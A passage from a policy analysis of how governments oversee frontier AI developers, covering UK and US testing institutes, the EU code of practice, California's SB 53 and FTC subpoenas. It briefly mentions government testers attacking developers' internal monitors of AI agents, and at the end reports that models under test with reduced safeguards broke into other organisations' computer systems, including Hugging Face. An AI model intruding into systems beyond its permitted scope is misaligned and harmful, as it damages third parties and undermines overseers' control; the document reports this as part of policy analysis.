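The press found out about the skipped test within about a week, so secrecy did not protect Anthropic from embarrassment. The decision did the company no other obvious harm. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". By the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November, the institute was again testing Anthropic's newest model before release.

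Developers can also use other testers. Anthropic named both government institutes as testers in its documentation for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The executive summary for Mythos 5.1 named METR, a research organisation outside government, as having tested the model's ability to speed up AI research. Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned external testing without naming the testers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the documentation for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on METR's findings. Anthropic also planned to have METR carry out an independent review after its July incidents. METR may do this work as well as a government would, but a company that can choose its reviewers can fall out with one of them and still tell customers that outsiders have tested its model.

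### Safety cases, frameworks and internal monitors

The institutes have come closest to governance in their work on how developers manage risk. In September 2024 the UK institute called for submissions to an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks like those that companies had promised in Seoul. Around the same time it started work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them, and the institute hoped they would help AI developers put their frameworks into practice.

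The institute's published work on safety cases consists mainly of templates and examples. In November 2024 it showed how to write part of a case that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, and in May 2025 it published an example for safeguards against misuse. This was useful groundwork, because a supervisor can check the evidence in a company's written argument and ask who approved it. But a template is advice to the whole industry, and the institute's list of publications includes no review of a company's actual safety case or of whether a company obeyed its own framework.

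OpenAI has since taken up the idea. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue a major run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. If OpenAI writes these documents, an institute could ask for them well before a model is ready for release.

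The UK institute has also begun to test defences inside the companies. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch for harmful behaviour by AI agents. If the institute had asked to test the monitors at Larkfield, the invented company, it would have learned at once that there were none, but not how managers treated the security staff.

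In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) went further and described the technical practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need. One reason it gives is that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The proposal shifts the institute's attention from finished models to how companies build them. The institute wants to work out these practices with the companies, and they may later inform formal standards. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", so each company can decide whether to follow the advice.

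Institute staff probably learn things about the companies that go unrecorded. Anthropic has credited government testers with challenging its assumptions about how much evidence it needs, how it monitors models after release and how quickly it can respond to trouble. Giving this advice on managing risk probably required frank conversations about how the company works. People who met OpenAI's engineers every week must also have formed opinions about which teams had influence and which were short of time. Nothing published indicates that they wrote these opinions down, compared them with other evidence or took them to a board.

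In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI aligned with human values, replied that he believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. One resignation does not show what a company's culture is like. A supervisor would want to know how many colleagues agreed with Coxon, whether he had raised his concerns internally and what managers did about them. The Banking Standards Board used surveys and focus groups to ask bank employees such questions. Neither institute has published anything similar.

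### Practice against the seven-part test

The table compares what the institutes and companies have done with the seven conditions for continuing supervision, whatever their agreements say.

| Condition | What happened in practice | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing entitlement to information | Developers supplied unprotected models, safeguard designs and some internal policies, but decided for themselves what to supply | No |
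| Coverage of the whole firm | Testers examined models, safeguards and some internal monitors, with no published work on boards, pay or staff | Only at the edges |
| Regular cycle that does not depend on releases | OpenAI met the UK institute about weekly in mid-2025, and the institute has tracked the same properties since May 2026, but new models still largely set the timetable | In part |
| Written findings | The UK institute gave OpenAI detailed reports of product weaknesses, but no finding about management is public | For products only |
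| Follow-up | Testers attacked repaired safeguards again | For safeguards, largely |
| Consequence if the firm does nothing | No published case | No |
| Durability | Work continued through a change of American administration, but Anthropic left the UK institute out of one release | In part |

The institutes followed up better than the SEC did with Bear Stearns, because the UK institute's testers tried to break OpenAI's repairs after they were made. The institutes did this without any power to compel a repair.

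But the companies had strong business reasons to make these repairs. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's computer is bad for business, and OpenAI fixed it in a day. Restructuring its safeguards presumably took Anthropic more work, but it could keep selling its models in the meantime. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because an institute objected, or to have refused an institute's request to do so. Institutes may have made such requests in private. So far, the public record shows that developers will act on unwelcome technical findings from officials they trust, but not what they would do if the findings concerned a chief executive's judgement or a release worth billions.

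## The US institute under changing political direction, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic showed how easily a developer can step back from a voluntary relationship when it left the UK institute out of one release in September 2026. In the United States, the government has changed the relationship more than any company has. Between June 2025 and November 2026 it renamed its institute twice, changed the institute's mission, renegotiated the existing agreements and stopped publishing test results. The institute also lost two directors, and the government began moving its senior staff closer to the White House.

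### Two new names

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Axios had reported that the institute would probably turn from making AI safer to speeding it up. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the center the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, joint research and best practice.

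The institute's officials also have to defend American technology against foreign regulation, so they would find it awkward to tell an AI company's board that the company is badly run. MPs made a similar complaint about the Bank of England in 1976.

The institute kept testing models after it was renamed. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, and found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The government remained interested in testing American models after mid-2025.

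The second renaming, in autumn 2026, seems to have been mostly a change of vocabulary. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a general description of its AI work last revised on 30 September 2026, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards, the usual work of a standards agency.

### Agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST described all five agreements but did not publish their terms, so the best available comparison is between its two announcements.

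| | Announcement of August 2024 | Announcement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with the first two on new terms |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Purpose | Research on capabilities and risks, and on ways to reduce the risks | National security testing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear view of international competition in AI |
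| Testers | The US institute, giving feedback in close collaboration with the UK institute | The US institute and evaluators from across the US government |
| Classified settings | Not mentioned | Included |

NIST also reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, though it did not list them. That is a lot of work for a small office, and it suggests that the developers kept supplying models through the changes of administration and mission.

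The other agencies' evaluators give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the institute convenes. This could make the tests much better, because an official who works on defending networks knows things about attackers that a standards agency doesn't. It also means a developer no longer deals only with the small technical team it may have come to trust.

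The companies may also have signed because they hoped that more voluntary testing would make compulsory testing less likely. According to Axios, the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering executive action on AI, including a requirement for the government to clear new models in advance.

### The executive order of June 2026

The order that followed was milder than those reports had suggested. Some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but both the late May draft and the final text ruled out such a system. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May and then cancelled it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser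 on AI. Musk's company had signed a testing agreement weeks before, so a developer can accept voluntary tests while its owner opposes measures that might lead to regulation.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It was to work like this:

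1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how good models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model that it is still developing falls into this category.
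3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30-day period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. This gives the government earlier access than a 30-day period ending at the public release would. However, 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. The May draft allowed up to 90 days.

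The order also covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition. The order does not mention a developer's board, its safety staff or how it uses models internally.

The Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Department of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, acting for Homeland Security) were in charge of designing the framework. They had to consult several White House officials and the director of NIST. The order does not mention the institute, although NIST had described it four weeks earlier as the industry's primary point of contact.

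Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order to block a release, but the clause does not limit their other legal powers. Within two weeks the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company was disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). According to 张's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, the institute did not play a central part in the dispute. The government lifted the controls at the end of June, once Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan.

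Critics attacked the word "voluntary" from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order would do almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use open-ended orders to gain control over other parts of AI development. The Anthropic case gives Thierer's complaint some support, because a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models will hesitate to refuse when asked to share its own.

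### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration met its deadline. An official told reporters in early August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

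The White House previewed the framework to a selected group of companies in August, generally leaving out smaller developers and those that publish their models' code. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for the text in an open letter. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers because everyone else has to guess what the government will want.

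On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a campaign group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. It sued on 1 September. In the group's view, officials are now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, with no oversight from Congress (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). That claim goes further than the order's text, which gives no official the power to stop a release.

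In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that he was astonished at the speed but thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then agreed to narrow its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found under the narrower terms. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the government's September agreement with the group.

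The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026. One of the government's reasons for withholding it is that disclosure could do grave damage to national security.
- The record that the government offered as covering the legal authority is a draft executive order from May, which includes discussion between White House officials and government lawyers.
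- The other 28 records are nearly all emails to AI developers, naming the partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

The dates in the last item show that officials were clearing early users of AI models about five weeks before the framework was final. The government also said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, so developers seem to have proposed customers and officials approved them. A company that wants its best customers to have a model early therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government. The Bank of England had similar influence when it decided which firms could move up its ladder of privileges.

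In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark classified, since a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would interest potential attackers. It is harder to see why the government would need to keep secret how long a developer has to wait or what happens if the developer disagrees with a result. Bank supervisors keep their findings about individual banks secret but publish the standards they apply.

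### Directors, budget and reports

In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as the institute's director, and forced him out after four days. According to 张's article, the Washington Post reported that his time at Anthropic was the reason. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. If the report is right, the institute lost its director over the administration's dispute with one developer, although any government has good reason to check an official's ties to a company he will be testing.

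Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, replaced him. Fall was an experienced official with no obvious conflict of interest. He resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*) and gave no public reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The institute still had no permanent director in November.

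That month an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Continuing supervision would cost much more. Teams like the Federal Reserve's, with 15 to 20 people for each of the five developers with agreements, would require 75 to 100 people. The budget would allow $100,000 to $133,000 per person, including pay and computing. Companies that hire AI specialists pay far more than that, and the institute would have no money left for testing models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

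The institute has also stopped publishing reports on what the leading models can do. The administration reportedly told it to stop in June 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Without scores like those the institute published in 2024, the public has to rely on what the developers choose to release, or on the UK institute, which still publishes.

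Supervision can work well even when its results are not published. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also kept its evaluations from the public, but other utilities and the insurer knew the grades and could put pressure on a plant that did badly. There is no sign that the US institute's unpublished results reach anyone who could put similar pressure on AI developers, apart from other officials.

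### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

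Supporters of the move argue that it could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Recent events support them. While the institute was inside the Commerce Department, the June order left it out and it had little part in the export-control dispute. In July it was also missing from the agencies named for Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI.

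Critics fear that officials could alter or play down the institute's findings to please the technology industry, or let politics decide questions about cyberattacks and bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such a body would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Protect Democracy also worries about bias against AI companies. It accuses the administration of retaliating against those that refused to allow certain uses of their technology.

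No one has published evidence that the White House changed a test result, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such a change because the institute no longer publishes its results. The critics can also cite the treatment of Burns as an example of political interference, while the money that supporters expect had not arrived by November. On balance, the critics have the stronger case, at least until the administration gives the institute a larger budget and lets it publish again.

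The new arrangement may not last either. In October, shortly after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the task force did not include CISA, which the June order had put among the agencies in charge. Between May and October, a developer could reasonably have treated first the institute, then the NSA, then Clayton as its most important government contact.

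### What the government can change without the companies

The government is as free to leave a voluntary oversight arrangement as the company is, though discussions usually concentrate on the company. The SEC's programme for investment banks ended in 2008 because the SEC's chairman closed it. The American institute's agreements have survived, and more developers have joined, but the administration has redirected them towards national security and stopped the public from seeing the results. New terms in the agreements required the developers' consent, but the developers had no say over who would run the institute or where its findings would go.

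The head of a bank supervisor has a guaranteed minimum term, whereas Burns lasted four days. Legislation would not solve everything, as the SEC's neglect of its compulsory programme showed, but it would let members of Congress complain that officials are failing to carry out the law. That complaint is much harder to make about a duty that officials took on voluntarily and never published.

This flexibility could also help a commerce secretary who wanted the institute to look at companies' governance. If Lutnick could renegotiate agreements to fit a new strategy, a later secretary could ask for access to board papers and interviews with safety staff without waiting for Congress, and the companies might even accept. But the next secretary could drop those terms just as quickly, and the institute would lose much of what a supervisor gains by following the same firm for years.

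Developers also have to consider who might read what they hand over. The June order calls for limits on how officials use and disclose what they learn from covered models, though any detailed rules are presumably in the secret framework. A company may accept the risk that other officials will see its test results. It would be more cautious about a record of how its managers overruled the security staff, which could embarrass it in an unrelated dispute with the White House. If Larkfield, the invented developer, were arguing with the administration about a military contract, its lawyers would probably advise it to keep such records away from an institute whose leaders reported to the administration. A member of the security staff who wanted to raise a concern would also have to wonder whether the institute official she spoke to was acting as a tester or on the administration's behalf in that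 dispute.

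## Statutory powers beside voluntary access in Britain, the European Union and the United States, 2024 to 2026

A developer worried about how officials will use its disclosures can stay out of a voluntary arrangement, but it can't opt out of a law. By December 2026 the European Union could demand documents from developers and fine them, California required them to publish how they managed catastrophic risks, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was demanding testimony from executives. Britain's institute had obtained early access to developers' models without any legal power, and the government had been promising a law for more than two years.

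### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After it won, officials began drafting a bill. *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, cites press reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Binding commitments would have been harder for a company to abandon, and arm's-length status would have given the UK institute some protection from a change of government. Ministers have not introduced the bill, and the institute has since moved closer to them, into the Cabinet Office.

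MPs pressed Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, on the delay in July 2026. His answers, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), are the fullest defence a minister has given of relying on companies' consent. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained access to unreleased models through a statute, and Britain was the only one to have obtained it at all from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited this to the institute's staff, who were good enough to be useful to the companies. He did not rule out legislation, but he wanted anyone proposing to replace a working method to show that the new one would work as well.

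Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, thought this access was less useful than it sounded. He said the institute could not verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had produced only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that the tests had fallen short and offered to send details. He conceded that Britain could not stop a model's release and called the country's ability to get access "very tenuous".

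Narayan's comparison with other countries cannot show that statutory access fails if hardly anyone has tried it. However, Maynard's examples don't prove that a statute would help. A law that entitled the institute to see every model could leave the testers just as short of time if it let the company choose the release date.

In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The interruption lasted 17 days. In his written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan described weeks of talks with the developers and the American government, including at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, such as Google's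 Gemini 4 Argon.

Ministers could reasonably say they had recovered access without a law, but they had needed high-level diplomacy, and the companies' goodwill had not prevented the interruption. A statute might have given a developer a reason to refuse the White House: a legal duty in a country where it sells its products. It might also have left the developer with contradictory instructions from two governments. Most companies would then probably obey Washington, whose export controls in June had kept two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

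### Ministers reconsider

In September a British government spokesperson said ministers "should not assume" existing law would always be sufficient, Business Quarter reported in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

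In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but warned against relying on law alone. He gave the example of child labour in the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because nobody had the capacity to enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example shows why a statute needs skilled staff, but those inspectors also had a legal right to enter a mill, which the institute's hundred or so specialists do not have at an AI company.

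The institute has not publicly asked for such a right, and the technical practices it published on the day of Narayan's speech were only advice.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry. Smith's critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), reads the amendment much more broadly, saying it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could come within the law through its customers, for example as a critical supplier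 to an energy company that used its model.

Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation already delays them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures only weakly support her argument. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, and even if the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected about 4% of releases. A short delay could still be harmful if the delayed model was the best one for finding flaws in British networks.

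On 18 November the same committee of MPs, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praised the institute and identified three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last problem is the hardest to fix with better relationships, because it arises only when the two sides have failed to agree. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including statutory access to models, controls on companies' internal use of them, a power to halt a release, and protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten headings is about how a developer's board or managers make decisions.

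In December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told a conference in Doha that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and that such evaluation should become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected legislation to compel independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports both statements. Reynolds argued that a British law could do little to slow development in the United States and China, and might deprive Britain of the technology it needs to defend itself. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks go away.

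The government now hopes to agree common safeguards with other countries when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, but has kept open the possibility of acting at home sooner. Reynolds's point about access is strong against a law that delays releases, but much weaker against a duty to answer questions about a past release or to let officials interview safety staff. Neither duty would keep a product from British customers. Ministers have said little about such duties because they have mostly debated testing.

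### The European code and the power behind it

The EU legislated first. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. The Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone other parts of the Act but not the enforcement date for general-purpose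 models.

These powers do not guarantee what the UK institute gets by agreement. The AI Office has the right to test a model mainly when it cannot tell from documents whether a developer is complying, or when it is investigating a serious risk. It can learn about a powerful model early, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the Act's threshold. But notification does not give the Office weeks with an unprotected version of the model before release, so Narayan's claim about Britain's unusual position may still hold.

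The EU has gone furthest on governance, through a voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Act is vague about how a developer should manage serious risks, so the Commission had independent experts draw up the code, which it published in July 2025. A company that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it obeys the Act. Companies that don't sign it have the same legal duties but must convince the AI Office by other means that they comply.

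OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act.

The eighth commitment in the safety chapter covers who in a company is responsible for serious risks. Signatories agree to assign oversight to a board committee or another suitably independent body, to make particular senior managers answerable for the risks in their own areas, and to have someone outside the core business monitor how those managers handle them. They also agree to have internal or external auditors check the arrangements, and to give everyone involved enough staff and money.

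Under the same commitment, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The code suggests several signs of one: leaders set the right tone, staff can challenge decisions about risk, pay and promotion do not encourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys show that employees are comfortable raising concerns, and managers act on those concerns. Many of these signs resemble items in the Banking Standards Board's questionnaire. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities.

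If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had signed the code, the AI Office could ask how the product chief's bonus and the whistleblower's missed promotion were consistent with its commitment. An official at the UK institute could ask the same questions, but could not cite anything Larkfield had signed.

This is the best evidence that a legal power can widen what companies will agree to. The 2025 memoranda with Britain contained nothing about boards or risk culture, yet the same three developers accepted detailed terms on both when they needed a way to comply with the Act. This may be partly because the Commission asked for such terms and Britain did not. Even so, so many companies probably would not have accepted this much detail if refusing had no legal consequences.

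It is less clear what developers have disclosed under those terms, because they send their safety reports to the AI Office in confidence and the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months by December 2026. Like the Dutch central bank, the office would find it hard to prove in court that the tone set by a company's leaders broke any rule. The Act allows for informal dealings, since the office can open a "structured dialogue" before it sends a formal demand. But a developer can be fined for supplying incomplete or misleading information, which gives its lawyers a reason to read every answer first. An OpenAI engineer who tells a British tester about a half-understood fault at their weekly meeting does not expose the company to such a fine.

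### Frameworks that became legal duties in California and New York

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including through internal governance. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. They also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. That timetable does not depend on model releases, which is also true of bank supervision but only partly true of the institutes' work. However, SB 53 does not give the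 office a bank examiner's power to go into a company and check.

The whistleblower provisions reach further into a company. A developer may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law. It must give them a way to report anonymously inside the company and update them each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter. If Larkfield's security staff had believed the unwatched model posed a danger of that kind, they could have got their concern to the board anonymously.

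New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the California law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and has no whistleblower scheme of its own. To oversee developers, it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff will therefore have colleagues who know how to question a board and follow up a finding, although the law gives the office far fewer duties than bank examiners have.

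The first year of California's SB 53 offers some evidence that a legal duty to disclose need not replace voluntary disclosure. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It said the voluntary policy would describe what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. The law did, however, lead the company to separate what it could be penalised for from what it merely hoped to do.

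In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this and called the relevant wording ambiguous. Before 2026 such an accusation could have embarrassed the company, but now it could also lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. That gives OpenAI more reason to argue about the exact words and to draft the next version of its framework narrowly. However, the law also gave outsiders a fixed text to hold the company to, which the Seoul pledges never did.

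How much more the law achieves will depend on how officials implement it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will also matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### Federal bills and the FTC

Congress has not given the US institute any comparable power over developers. In October 2026, Congress and the president were still far from agreeing on what government's role should be, according to *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Baird proposed a bipartisan commission to define that role, but thought some steps could not wait for it, such as requiring developers to accept embedded independent reviewers, much like resident bank examiners.

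Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

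The draft shows that a developer with long experience of voluntary testing was willing to accept some legal duties. A court hearing would also protect companies from a government that wanted to punish them for other reasons, which Anthropic had cause to worry about after its disputes with the administration. But the critics were right that the threshold was too high. By the time officials can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it is usually too late to correct a bad decision easily. Bank supervisors do most of their work long before that, while a weakness is still far from becoming a crisis. With only this court power, the institute would still depend on developers' goodwill for any lesser concern.

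The FTC already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

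Within a few months the FTC had sought internal records of what went wrong and executives' explanations under legal compulsion. Neither institute is publicly known to have requested such evidence. However, the FTC investigates whether a company has treated consumers unfairly or misled them. It does not return every year to check whether the safety team has enough staff, and it might have little reason to act against a badly run company that had deceived nobody.

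Both developers kept dealing with the institutes during the inquiry, which is evidence against the belief that compulsion makes companies stop talking. About a week after the subpoenas became public, Anthropic published its analysis of the accident in the UK institute's cyber tests, including unflattering facts about its own model. The institute also still got early access to Mythos 5.2.

That is encouraging, but the institute had already disclosed the incident in August, so Anthropic would have gained little by staying silent. The inquiry is more likely to affect informal exchanges that outsiders don't see. Investigators could ask for the messages developers sent when they gave testers unfinished safeguards or records of known vulnerabilities. Engineers who know this may still tell the institute about problems, but they have a reason to do so by telephone rather than in writing.

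## Governance pledges to the White House, September to December 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. In September they and three other companies promised the White House that they would check their safety controls at every level up to the board. This was the most detailed promise about governance that developers had made to the American government, and they made it to the president rather than to the institute.

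### Who heard about the incidents, and when

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced in mid-July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not yet know which model was behind the agent (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said in a public statement that two of its own models were behind the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced.

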